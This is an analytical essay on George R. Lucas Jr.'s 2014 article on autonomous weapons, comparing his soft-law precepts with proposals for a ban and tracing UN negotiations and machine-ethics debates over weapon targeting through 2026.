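# George R. Lucas Jr.'s "Automated Warfare" (2014): how to regulate autonomous weapons without banning them

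## The article, its author and the debate it joined

George R. Lucas Jr.'s *Automated Warfare* is a 2014 article in the *Stanford Law & Policy Review* on the ethics and law of military robots. Lucas, a philosopher who taught American naval officers, surveys how armed forces and security agencies use uncrewed vehicles and reviews the debate over whether states should outlaw machines that choose their own targets. He opposes a ban and proposes a set of working rules instead. When he wrote, the United States had been killing people with remotely piloted aircraft for about a decade, and campaigners had only recently begun to press for a treaty against the next step, weapons that fire without a person's decision.

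Lucas earned his first degree in physics and then, in 1978, a doctorate in philosophy at Northwestern University. In 2013 he was a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, and Distinguished Chair in Ethics at the US Naval Academy. Penn Law's *George R. Lucas, Jr* (2019) lists his books on humanitarian intervention, military anthropology, cyber warfare and other subjects. He has also been president of the International Society for Military Ethics, according to a profile by Jacob Sandstrom.

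Lucas probably wrote the article in response to a call for papers. In June 2013 the journal's editors invited submissions to a symposium volume, "War in the Digital Age", due the following spring. In Stanford Law & Policy Review's *Article Solicitation* (2013), they wrote that most analysts focus on the problems new technology creates for the laws of war, and asked whether it might also solve some of war's old problems. The call does not name Lucas, but its date and subject fit his article, and he clearly answers yes to the editors' question.

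### How much the machine does alone

A *remotely piloted vehicle*, such as the American Predator or Reaper drone, has no crew on board. A pilot steers it from a distance and fires any weapons it carries. A *semi-autonomous system* carries out its orders alone but refers certain decisions to a human. Lucas's example is an uncrewed submarine that searches and reports by itself, with standing orders to check with headquarters before it enters forbidden waters.

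An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. This is close to the US Defense Department's definition, which CERL, a centre for ethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania, quoted to introduce a conference on such weapons in November 2014.

Navies already own borderline cases of autonomous weapons. Warships, for example, carry the Phalanx gun to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson and Waxman group it with the Patriot and Iron Dome missile defences as systems whose operation a human can override. Sparrow and Lucas (2016) concede in a footnote to *When Robots Rule the Waves* that such a gun is autonomous on some accounts. Anderson and Waxman expect automation to keep advancing in small steps, so there may never be a moment when everyone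 agrees that the autonomous weapon has arrived.

Military engineers have a practical reason to want autonomy, and it is strongest under water. Signals travel badly there, and a submarine that transmits reveals its position. Sparrow and Lucas therefore treat the ability to operate alone as a requirement for an effective uncrewed submarine. Drones flying over open country don't have these problems, so the aircraft that made uncrewed warfare famous are among the machines with the least need to act alone.

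### The rules such a machine would have to keep

The *law of armed conflict*, also called international humanitarian law, is the body of international rules on how the parties to a war may fight, whether or not the war itself is justified. It limits their choice of weapons and, as Donovan Phillips points out, obliges states to consider whether a new weapon is compatible with it. The law therefore applies to robots even though nobody had them in mind when drafting the treaties.

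Two of these rules matter most for the argument about robots. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at military targets, so a crew may torpedo a destroyer but not a passenger ferry. *Proportionality* requires that the harm they expect to do to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage they seek. Suppose a pilot finds two enemy soldiers resting beside a crowded clinic. The pilot may know who is a combatant and still have to hold fire, because the bomb would kill dozens of patients for almost no military gain. To follow both rules, software would have to recognise military targets and also weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which is probably harder.

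Lucas is a little careless with proportionality. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, a companion essay published in the *Utah Law Review* the year before the Stanford article, Lucas (2013) glosses it as "economy of force". That sounds like a rule against using more firepower than the job needs. A machine could obey such a rule and still kill far too many civilians in attacking a trivial target.

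*Rules of engagement* are a military's own orders on when and how its troops may use force, and they can forbid what the law allows. A patrol may have orders to shoot only if someone shoots first, even when enemy soldiers in plain view would be lawful targets. These rules may be easier to program than the law, since commanders can write them for one mission in one place.

### The writing of 2007 to 2013

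Lucas dates the start of the modern debate to a 2007 essay by the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, who later became his co-author. Sparrow (2007) wrote *Killer Robots* in response to a US Army project that aimed to have a "robot army" ready by 2012. He asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that we would call a war crime if a soldier did it. He considers the people who designed the machine, the officer who sent it and the machine itself, and finds that none of them can fairly take the blame. Because he also holds that somebody must be able to take it, he concludes that armies must not use such weapons. Better engineering alone cannot answer this argument, because it does not depend on robots being clumsy or inaccurate.

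The political scientist Armin Krishnan used the same title for a 2009 book on whether autonomous weapons are legal and ethical. By then the US Navy had paid for a survey of more than a hundred pages, *Autonomous Military Robotics*, which Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) wrote at California Polytechnic State University for the Office of Naval Research. According to an announcement by their research group, the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group (2009), the survey covers rival ways of programming a robot to behave (top-down, from explicit rules, or bottom-up, from learning), just war theory, legal responsibility, accidental deaths, the spread of the technology to other countries and even the rights of robots. Patrick Lin said in the announcement that the public was generally surprised to hear how large a part robots already played in the military.

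Peter W. Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, did most to change that. Lucas calls Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) enormously influential, and in 2016 Sparrow and Lucas still described it as the most widely read book on military robotics.

After that the positions hardened. In 2010 the *Journal of Military Ethics* published the roboticist Ronald Arkin's case for "ethical autonomy" in uncrewed systems and, in the same volume, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's "Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting". That year it also published an essay by the philosopher Bradley Strawser arguing that armies have a duty to their own people to employ uncrewed aircraft. Anthologies followed, and M. Shane Riza, an American air force colonel, wrote a book about drones from the operator's point of view.

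Lawyers are largely missing from this list. Lucas complains in the Stanford article that most of the work deals with ethics because legal scholars had paid little attention to where robots stand in international law. In the Utah essay he contrasts this with cyber warfare, where lawyers rather than ethicists had written nearly all of the work. The main exception he names for robots, which he holds up as a model, is *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, a 2011 law review article by Marchant, Allenby and colleagues. Lucas is one of its eleven authors, as are Arkin and Lin.

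The complaint fits the early years better than it fits 2013, because lawyers were catching up while Lucas was writing. *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, a bibliography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, includes Philip Alston on robotic weapons and human rights law (2012) and William Marra and Sonia McNeil on how to regulate the next generation of war machines (2013). In February 2013 the military lawyer Michael Schmitt defended the weapons' legality in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, whose subtitle, "A Reply to the Critics", shows that a debate was already under way. Schmitt and Thurnher soon followed with a longer treatment, *Out of the Loop* (2013), which cites several earlier legal articles.

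The imbalance was reversed at sea. When Sparrow and Lucas looked into uncrewed ships and submarines in 2016, they found a small body of legal work on the status of such craft, some of it ten years old, and hardly anything on the ethics. The imbalance Lucas noticed in 2013 probably had more to do with drones, which had absorbed nearly everyone's attention, than with lawyers.

### Separating the robot from the killing

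Lucas thinks that drones distorted the ethical debate too. The Predator and the Reaper were the best-known robots because the United States used them for targeted killing, the practice of picking out and killing particular adversaries. Arguments about robots therefore kept turning into arguments about American policy. Lucas wants to treat the tactics of targeted killing and their long-term strategic consequences separately from the moral problems of what he calls the "vastly wider" development and use of uncrewed systems.

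Lucas is logically right to separate targeted killing from autonomy. A government can kill a named enemy with a sniper or a bomb from a crewed aircraft, and the usual objections (who put the name on the list, on what evidence, in whose territory) apply equally. Those objections don't concern autonomy even when the weapon is a drone, because a human pilot decides to fire. A machine that hunts for sea mines by itself raises questions of safety and reliability, even though it isn't used for targeted killing.

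The separation is harder to maintain in practice. It assumes that the policy would be much the same without the machine, but a drone puts no pilot at risk, which removes one of a government's usual reasons for restraint. Douglas Pryer made a similar complaint in a 2013 *Military Review* article whose subtitle, as CNAS gives it, begins "Why Increasingly 'Perfect' Weapons Help Perpetuate our Wars". If he is right, part of what people dislike about targeted killing does belong to the ethics of robots. Lucas's distinction is still useful for sorting objections, but it does not show that objections about policy are irrelevant to a decision to build the machine.

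Setting drone strikes aside, Lucas says that some of the most effective and justifiable uses of military robots have been unarmed and on the ground. Robots explored booby-trapped caves at Tora Bora in Afghanistan, and others carry the wounded off a battlefield, take roadside bombs apart or help in humanitarian relief. He expects much of the promising future work to happen at sea and underwater.

Lucas also expects some of the machines to be used domestically. The abstract offers guidance for immigration control, border surveillance, drug interdiction and domestic law enforcement, and the opening pages add combating kidnapping and human trafficking, and relief after hurricanes, floods, earthquakes and wildfires. Lucas says hardly anyone had thought about these uses, apart from worrying about privacy.

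This widening helps his case somewhat. A prohibition sounds attractive if "military robot" means a Reaper over a village, but if the term also covers a machine that digs people out of rubble, a badly drafted prohibition has an obvious drawback. The widening also creates a difficulty that Lucas passes over rather quickly. The law of armed conflict governs wars, while police officers and border guards work under stricter rules and may not shoot a suspect on sight merely because he belongs to the other side. In the Utah essay, Lucas compares Taliban fighters with the armed agents of drug cartels and says that neither can claim a fair fight. He is right about fairness, since nobody thinks the police should match a cartel's weapons, but the comparison leaves open how much force a machine may use against a smuggler. A robot that met the standard for a battlefield could still be far too ready to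 kill at a border.

### The thesis and the Utah essay

According to the abstract, Lucas first discusses "robot morality", or whether programmers could give a machine a working model of moral reasoning, and what the answer means for the reliability, safety and effectiveness of autonomous systems, armed or unarmed. He then turns to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wants armed autonomous systems outlawed, and to the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach, who wants international law to class them as *mala in se*, evil in themselves. Finally, Lucas makes his own proposal, a list of soft-law precepts (guidelines that no court enforces). Following Marchant and colleagues, he uses the list to sum up the debate's lessons and its "areas of provisional consensus", and he says the precepts reflect a growing international consensus on how to use and govern such weapons.

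Lucas claims here both that the precepts are good and that people are coming to agree on them. The second claim is surprising, because the abstract has just named two groups who disagree. Sparrow, whose essay opens Lucas's survey of the literature, co-founded the committee that wants the ban, and in 2016 he and Lucas still put themselves on different sides. But there is some common ground, since Lucas credits one precept, which forbids leaving the decision to attack solely to a machine, to the philosopher Peter Asaro, another of the committee's founders.

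In the Utah essay, Lucas is more cautious about how far people agree on his precepts. He asks readers whether he has stated them correctly, how widely they are held and what he has left out. He is also more open about his motives. For a philosopher, he has strikingly little patience with moral talk. He writes that the language of ethics "has served us poorly" in this field because people mean incompatible things by it and engineers hear it as hostility to technology. He would rather give engineers a specification and tell them to stop until they can meet it.

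The two pieces use the same method, argue against largely the same opponents and reach the same kind of result. The Utah essay also covers cyber weapons, and it deals with Wallach in a footnote, while the Stanford abstract names him alongside the committee. The Utah essay prints all eleven precepts in full, numbered and named. The legal database vLex shows non-subscribers only the opening of the Stanford article, which ends before the first precept. The wording of the precepts therefore has to come from the Utah essay, and Lucas may have revised it for Stanford.

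## Ban autonomous weapons or regulate them

Suppose a navy may lawfully sink an enemy supply ship. It would be odd if the attack became unlawful because the captain sent an uncrewed submarine instead of a crewed one, since the war and the target are the same. In the Utah essay, Lucas states this idea as Precept 1, the Principle of Mission Legality, under which a mission that is legal and morally justified on all other grounds remains so when the technology changes. His examples are removing the pilot from the cockpit and replacing the pilot with "demonstrably reliable software".

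The two examples are less alike than Lucas suggests. A pilot who moves to a control room on the ground still decides when to fire, whereas software takes over that decision. Lucas relies on the words "demonstrably reliable" to justify treating them alike. Precept 1 is therefore only as good as his test of reliability, the modified Arkin test, which requires a machine to obey the law at least as reliably as humans do in similar circumstances.

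Precept 1 also has exceptions for weapons that a treaty already forbids, weapons that inflict superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and means of war "otherwise judged" to be *mala in se* (evil in themselves). No treaty named autonomous weapons when Lucas wrote. The rule on superfluous injury concerns wounds, and a bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or a program fired it. (In the 1990s the Red Cross tried to turn that rule into a medical test, which a weapon would fail if, for instance, more than a quarter of its victims died in the field. According to Marchant and colleagues, the United States and most other countries rejected the test.) Only the third exception might therefore cover autonomous weapons, and Lucas does not explain who decides which means of war are *mala in se*.

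Under Precept 2, governments owe their soldiers and security agents every possible reduction of risk on lawful missions. Lucas takes this from Bradley Strawser's argument about uncrewed aircraft. The precept makes using robots close to a duty, rather than just permissible. If a robot can search a cave, an officer needs a good reason to send a soldier instead. Taken alone, the precept is too strong, because a commander can also protect soldiers by bombing a building instead of sending them in to search it, which shifts the risk to people nearby. Lucas restricts the precept to missions that are otherwise lawful, and Precept 4 adds that forces must choose the means that promise the closest compliance with the law. But the legal standard of proportionality is loose, so a good deal of risk could still pass from soldiers to civilians.

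Under Precept 3, the enemy is owed no such protection and no equality of equipment. Lucas is answering people who find drones unfair because nobody can shoot the pilot. He thinks they confuse war with a jousting match, and points out that armies have always tried to have better weapons. But he words the precept too broadly. It describes adversaries as engaged in "presumably illegal and morally unjustifiable activities", which may fit the Taliban but not a conscript in a war between two states. According to a doctrine associated with the philosopher Michael Walzer, soldiers on both sides have the same moral standing whoever started the war. Lucas says in a footnote that he isn't rejecting this doctrine, and in that case Precept 3 means only that neither side owes the other a fair fight.

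The people who wanted a ban could accept that claim. Their quarrel was with the software's role in the killing.

### The proposals for a ban

Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in September 2009. They wanted an agreement modelled on those for nuclear and biological weapons. According to Marchant and colleagues, the committee asked states not to put military robots in space or nuclear weapons on any robotic system. Its 2010 workshop in Berlin produced a much broader demand, for an arms control regime prohibiting the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of autonomous weapons. Marchant and his co-authors thought the committee was still too small to start a new legal regime, but they noted that campaigners from outside government had led the effort that produced the treaty against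 landmines.

A larger organisation, Human Rights Watch, joined in November 2012, when it and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for an international ban on "killer robots". Within days the US Defense Department issued a directive on autonomy in weapons that promised careful testing and command. Wallach (2013), in *Terminating the Terminator*, saw the directive as an attempt to calm the public and head off restrictions. He wrote that even if Americans trusted the Pentagon to control its own machines, they had no reason to expect the same control from other countries or armed groups, and that the directive might well speed up an arms race.

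Wallach wanted international law to treat machines that pick targets and start using force as evil in themselves, as it already treats rape and biological weapons. He argued that machines lack empathy, cannot discriminate between targets, cannot weigh civilian casualties against a military objective and cannot be held responsible. As a first step, he proposed that President Obama sign an executive order declaring that a deliberate attack by a fully autonomous weapon, lethal or not, violates the law of war. He expected NATO to follow soon and an international agreement to come after that.

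Wallach described his plan as less than the absolute ban that Human Rights Watch wanted. It requires a responsible human in the loop for any *offensive* strike that harms a person, so a defensive weapon such as the Phalanx gun would probably remain legal. Unlike the Berlin demand, it limits what armies may deploy but does not restrict laboratories. However, its principle that machines should not make decisions harmful to humans is very broad, and would cover a police robot with a stun gun.

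### Lucas's objections and the replies

Lucas calls proposals to outlaw autonomous weapons premature, ill timed and ill informed. He says Human Rights Watch often misunderstood technical details, but he gives no example. His complaint about timing is stronger, because in 2013 nobody knew what these weapons would be able to do, and diplomats who write a treaty without knowing that may forbid the wrong thing.

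Wallach drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He thought states could still agree on limits because few manufacturers or governments yet saw an advantage they would have to give up. Marchant and colleagues, borrowing from David Collingridge's work on the control of technology, wrote that regulators at first know too little to justify restrictions, and that later the technology's backers are too entrenched to accept them. They concluded that people knew enough to begin choosing a form of governance and had little time left to do so. Lucas put his name to that conclusion in 2011, though it favours early action in general, not specifically a ban.

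States have sometimes restricted weapons before they became common, as in 1995, when they agreed on a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. The protocol forbids using them and trading in them, but not developing or stockpiling them. The precedent is imperfect because autonomy comes by degrees, which makes autonomous weapons harder to define than blinding lasers. The objection is also weaker now, since countries were already developing and using autonomous weapons by September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Use seems to have been limited so far. Activists cited in an Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but have not been widely deployed.

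The objection about enforcement is harder to answer. Lucas expects governments with little regard for international law to ignore a ban, and he fears that their defiance would weaken respect for law in general. Marchant and colleagues add that treaties apply only to states, that states can decline to join or later withdraw, and that terrorist groups are among the likely users of such robots. Discussing biological weapons, they also warn that limits based on quantity or intended use are exceptionally hard to verify without intrusive inspections. Limits on autonomy may be even harder to verify, because a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing anything an inspector could see on the airframe.

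This shows that some governments would break a ban. But it doesn't favour Lucas's alternative, because a government that would break a treaty is unlikely to follow voluntary precepts. Wallach didn't expect perfect obedience either, but he wanted a rule that would put the onus on whoever deployed the weapons.

Lucas also predicts that a ban would hold back rescue robots, which the campaigners do not want to prohibit. Whether it would depends largely on how the ban is drafted. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it allows medical research to continue. The article Lucas wrote with Marchant lists the activities that arms treaties have restricted separately, from research and testing to deployment, transfer and use. A treaty that banned only the use of autonomous weapons to attack people would hardly affect rescue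 robots.

Yet a treaty worded to exempt the rescue robot is harder to enforce, because inspectors find it difficult to check a rule that depends on a machine's purpose. A rule against all autonomous vehicles would be easier to check but would do the damage that Lucas fears. He does not combine his two objections, but they are stronger together than either is alone.

Lucas replies to Wallach briefly in a footnote. He accepts that if autonomous weapons were *mala in se*, Precept 1 would not cover them and his argument about mission legality would be moot. But he sees no obvious likeness between these weapons and rape or biological weapons, and he thinks Wallach relies on a largely discredited objection about accountability. The footnote does not mention the other half of Wallach's argument, the separate claim that machines cannot judge distinction and proportionality.

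Lucas could have answered better by pointing out that something evil in itself is wrong whatever the circumstances. Rape is evil in this sense because no improvement in technique would make it acceptable, but engineers might reduce a weapon's poor judgement of targets. Wallach calls that prospect highly speculative, which was reasonable in 2013, but his reply supports keeping the weapons out of use only until someone proves otherwise. He even suggested a five-year moratorium on deployment, while admitting that nobody expected weapons capable of precise targeting within that time. To show that the weapons are wrong however well they choose targets, he needs the argument about responsibility, or some argument that a person's death should never follow from a machine's choice.

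### Soft law

Instead of a ban, Lucas proposes soft law, a method he takes from Marchant and colleagues. As he describes it, the people who develop and use a technology agree on the limits of acceptable conduct and write them down as good practice. Almost anyone can produce such a code, including government agencies, companies, professional societies and campaign groups. A code is quicker to write than a treaty and easier to revise. The Foresight Institute, for example, had updated its guidelines for nanotechnology six times.

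The method had a great success, perhaps its greatest, in genetic engineering. Some early experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) had raised safety fears. In 1975 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and worked out guidelines for the research. The next year the US National Institutes of Health turned these into stricter guidelines and made them binding on the researchers it funded. Scientists around the world have largely complied.

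Asilomar is an encouraging example, but it succeeded partly because of circumstances that weapons designers do not share. The researchers were worried about accidents that could harm themselves and their neighbours, and a public funder could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. Arms manufacturers sell to defence ministries that want the weapons. Lucas tries to reproduce the funding pressure by having everyone who works on these systems sign the precepts before continuing, and by writing that requirement into government contracts. This could work well inside the United States, but it would put no pressure on laboratories in Russia or China.

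Marchant and his co-authors acknowledge that codes are not binding, are often vaguer than treaties, and do not outrank one another. In synthetic biology, the US government and two industry groups had each proposed a code for managing security risks, and nothing settled which one a company should follow. Lucas's eleven precepts could run into the same problem, since they have no more authority than a rival list from the committee that wants a ban. Marchant and his colleagues suspect that the main benefit of a code may come from the discussions needed to write it, which teach people about the problem and one another's limits. Lucas drafted his precepts first and invited discussion afterwards, so he may have missed some of this benefit.

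The 2011 article also covers tools other than codes. Governments can meet informally to coordinate policy, as the forty-one members of the Australia Group do to control exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They can declare a temporary moratorium, so Wallach's five-year pause would count as soft law. Or they can sign a framework convention, an agreement that starts with few duties and that members strengthen over time. The ozone treaties began this way, with a weak convention in Vienna that led to the much stronger Montreal Protocol.

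The two pieces that Lucas signed differ in emphasis. In the Utah essay, he proposes soft law instead of a "rush" towards unenforceable treaties. The 2011 article prescribes no particular form of oversight. It expresses doubt that a code alone would be enough, but suggests that a code might be the starting point for an eventual treaty.

### What states have done since

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to formulate the elements of an "instrument", which could be binding or non-binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient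 basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

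The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so it gives a better picture of what most governments want. Its disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). In the full Assembly, 152 states voted in favour that year and 166 the next (*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*). On 1 December 2025, 164 states voted in favour and 6 against, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

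The states outside the majority are important despite their small number. Computer Weekly reported that Russia and India voted against the 2023 draft in committee, while China, Israel, Iran and Türkiye abstained. In the full Assembly's 2024 vote, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea were opposed, but fifteen states abstained, including China, India, Israel, Poland and Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) points out that many of these countries have invested heavily in military AI. The United States neither opposed nor abstained in 2024, but it later moved closer to Russia's position, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

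These votes partly support Lucas's claim of a growing international consensus. The 2025 resolution affirms that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons, which is also Lucas's premise. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the resolution asked the Geneva group to finish its work with a view to future negotiations, so a vote for it did not endorse Lucas's precepts or a ban. Lucas also said that proposals for a ban did not reflect the concerns of most of those affected. If those affected are governments, a large majority now wants to move towards some kind of international agreement, which is further than he wanted to go.

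Soft law has made progress too. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dozens of states have endorsed. It has no legal force, but its signatories undertake, among other things, to review new systems for legality and to test them, which is fairly close to what Lucas had in mind. In November 2025 the Netherlands introduced a UN draft on military AI that proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. According to a UN transcript, the draft had 63 co-sponsors, and the Dutch gave assurances that the talks presumed no fixed endpoint. Governments evidently find it easier to support non-binding measures like these than to sign a treaty, but it is much less clear that doing so has ever stopped an army from fielding a weapon it wanted.

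The Convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, urged delegates to work towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that negotiations begin. But the Convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

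Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press reported the same outcome. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon, delegates were considering a "framework protocol", although few seemed to know what that would be, since the Convention is already a framework with protocols. The treaty's supporters then gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and neither was in the draft by half past three.

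The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not decide its legal status. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, according to ABC News.

Lucas predicted that many of the relevant parties would find a ban unacceptable, especially those with little regard for international law, and he has been largely right. He did not foresee how prominent his own country would be among them. His worry about enforcement remains untested because states have not yet agreed on any rule to enforce.

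Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the Convention. Supporters of the landmine ban took that route in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Marchant and colleagues noted that the United States was still reconsidering in 2010 whether to join, which suggests that a treaty can put some pressure even on states that stay out. That pressure has limits, since Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

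## Building a machine that keeps to the law, and testing it

Regulating autonomous weapons instead of banning them makes sense only if engineers can build one that obeys the law of armed conflict. Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argued that robots might eventually behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, and that even an imperfect improvement could save civilian lives. He gave his reasons in more detail in a chapter for the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017). A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It feels no fear or anger, and it could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Engineers could also keep it from fitting new information to earlier assumptions, a human habit that Arkin thinks may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian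 airliner in 1988.

Arkin designed a program called an ethical governor, which checks each attack before the robot carries it out. It blocks the attack if the law or the rules of engagement prohibit it, or if no commander has ordered it. He also proposed a variable called "guilt", which rises with each violation that a human reports. If it exceeds a set limit, the robot stops firing.

Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, replied that the governor relied on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. It cannot see, so it cannot tell a tank from "a granny in a wheelchair". He compared it with the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives on the radar if it is not friendly. The Harpy cannot detect whether the radar is beside an anti-aircraft gun or on the roof of a school.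 The law also gives programmers little help, because the 1977 treaty defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

Sharkey also objects to calling a machine ethical. Suppose the owner of a care home saves money by letting the residents freeze, and the law then forces him to install a thermostat locked at a safe temperature. The residents are better off, but nobody would call the thermostat ethical. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013) applies the same objection to Arkin's "guilt", which could just as well be called "weapons disabler".

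Lucas agrees with Sharkey about the language used to describe these machines. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical," he writes in the Utah essay. He says they need to be safe and reliable, with programming that conforms to the law and the rules of engagement. Like Arkin, he judges them by comparison with humans, and he names his test after Arkin.

This settles the less important half of the dispute. A machine that doesn't have to be moral still has to recognise a wounded soldier, and obeying the law is harder than Lucas makes it sound. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) gives the example of a 1907 rule against killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers read as a ban on assassination, though few people would guess that from the words. Another rule requires "all reasonable precautions" to protect civilians from attacks at sea or from the air, and what it demands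 depends almost entirely on what "reasonable" means. Soldiers learn to interpret such rules from training and ordinary experience, but a programmer has to find a way to represent them.

### The submarine and the sanctuary

Lucas chose an easier case for the Stanford article. In his scenario, a crewed American vessel sends out several uncrewed underwater vehicles to keep watch near islands that China and Japan both claim. One of them finds a rival's submarine surveying the seabed for mining. The submarine flees into a marine sanctuary run by a third country, perhaps the Philippines, which the vehicle is not allowed to enter. A human captain would have standing orders to ask headquarters for clearance or break off the chase. Lucas says it is relatively easy for engineers to program the vehicle to do the same.

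He is probably right, but mainly because he picked a convenient case. The sanctuary's boundary is a line on a chart, so the vehicle only has to determine its own position. This takes some care, since satellite navigation doesn't work under water and errors in position build up. The vehicle also always has a harmless option. If headquarters doesn't answer, it turns back and the navy loses some intelligence. A weapon guarding a ship against fast attack boats has no equally safe option, because the crew may die if it holds fire.

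Lucas had already worked on a design for such vehicles with three colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) wanted to use existing technology and do without humanlike artificial intelligence. They modeled the software on a submarine's chain of command. The lowest layer, the execution level, moves the rudder and controls the engine, as enlisted sailors do. The tactical level does the work of the officers on watch, such as avoiding obstacles, following a search pattern and keeping track of the surroundings. The strategic level takes the captain's place. It handles no measurements and chooses the next task based only on whether earlier tasks succeeded or failed.

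Their sample mission has four tasks followed by a return to base. Working backwards from the end gives the number of ways it can unfold:

| Task | After success | After failure | Paths from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Task 2 | Task 3 | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| 2. Take a sample in Area A | Task 3 | Task 5 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 3. Search Area B | Task 4 | Task 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 4. Meet a second vehicle | Task 5 | Task 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
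| 5. Return to base | Mission complete | Mission aborted | 1 + 1 = 2 |

A tester can try all 18 paths at a keyboard. The program prints an order, the tester types whether it succeeded, and the program prints the next order. Trying every path is possible because the mission is short and never loops back to an earlier task. A chain of twenty tasks, each with two outcomes, would have about a million paths, too many for a person to check but not for a computer. With an order to keep searching until something turns up, no list of paths could be complete.

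The designers add the law by putting a question before each task, such as whether the vehicle is outside a hazardous area. There can be several questions, but together they must produce a single yes or no, and a "no" counts as failing the task. The vehicle then takes the next step the mission already gives for failure. Brutzman and colleagues also consider recording legal failures separately, which would help investigators afterwards. If legal failures led to the same next steps as ordinary ones, the sample mission would have 87 paths, still few enough to test by hand.

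The paper contains an example of what such testing can catch. Under a rule printed above one test run, the vehicle must go to Goal 4, the rendezvous, if it cannot ethically search Area A. In the run below, it goes to Area B instead. This may be only a typing error, but anyone comparing the orders with the log would notice the mismatch before the vehicle sailed.

But in these tests a person types the yes or no, whereas at sea the answer has to come from sensors. Trying every combination of answers shows what the vehicle will do if it is told that a ship is hostile, but not whether the ship is hostile. Brutzman and colleagues write that engineers can "straightforwardly" program a vehicle never to target civilians, but they set aside the general problems of identifying targets, which are the ones Sharkey was complaining about. The design is convincing for a search mission with charted boundaries,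 but its list of tasks also includes "Attack" and "Demolish", for which the yes-or-no questions would be much harder to answer.

### Complications at sea

The sea ought to be one of the easier places to tell targets apart. Sonar and radar distinguish warships from civilian vessels fairly well, and there are few civilian submarines to confuse with military ones. In 2016 Sparrow and Lucas accepted this but found several cases that would still be hard for a machine.

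If a neutral country's warship is of the same class as the enemy's ships, the machine would have to tell them apart by their movements and behaviour. An enemy ship may also surrender by signal lights or flags, or be so badly damaged that it can neither fight nor signal. Merchant ships are even harder to judge, because a cargo ship carrying enemy troops can be a lawful target while an identical one carrying grain is not, and a robot probably can't send anyone aboard to check. Programmers could avoid many mistakes by letting the machine attack only ships that are firing, but it would then be of little use for surprise attacks or for keeping an enemy out of an area.

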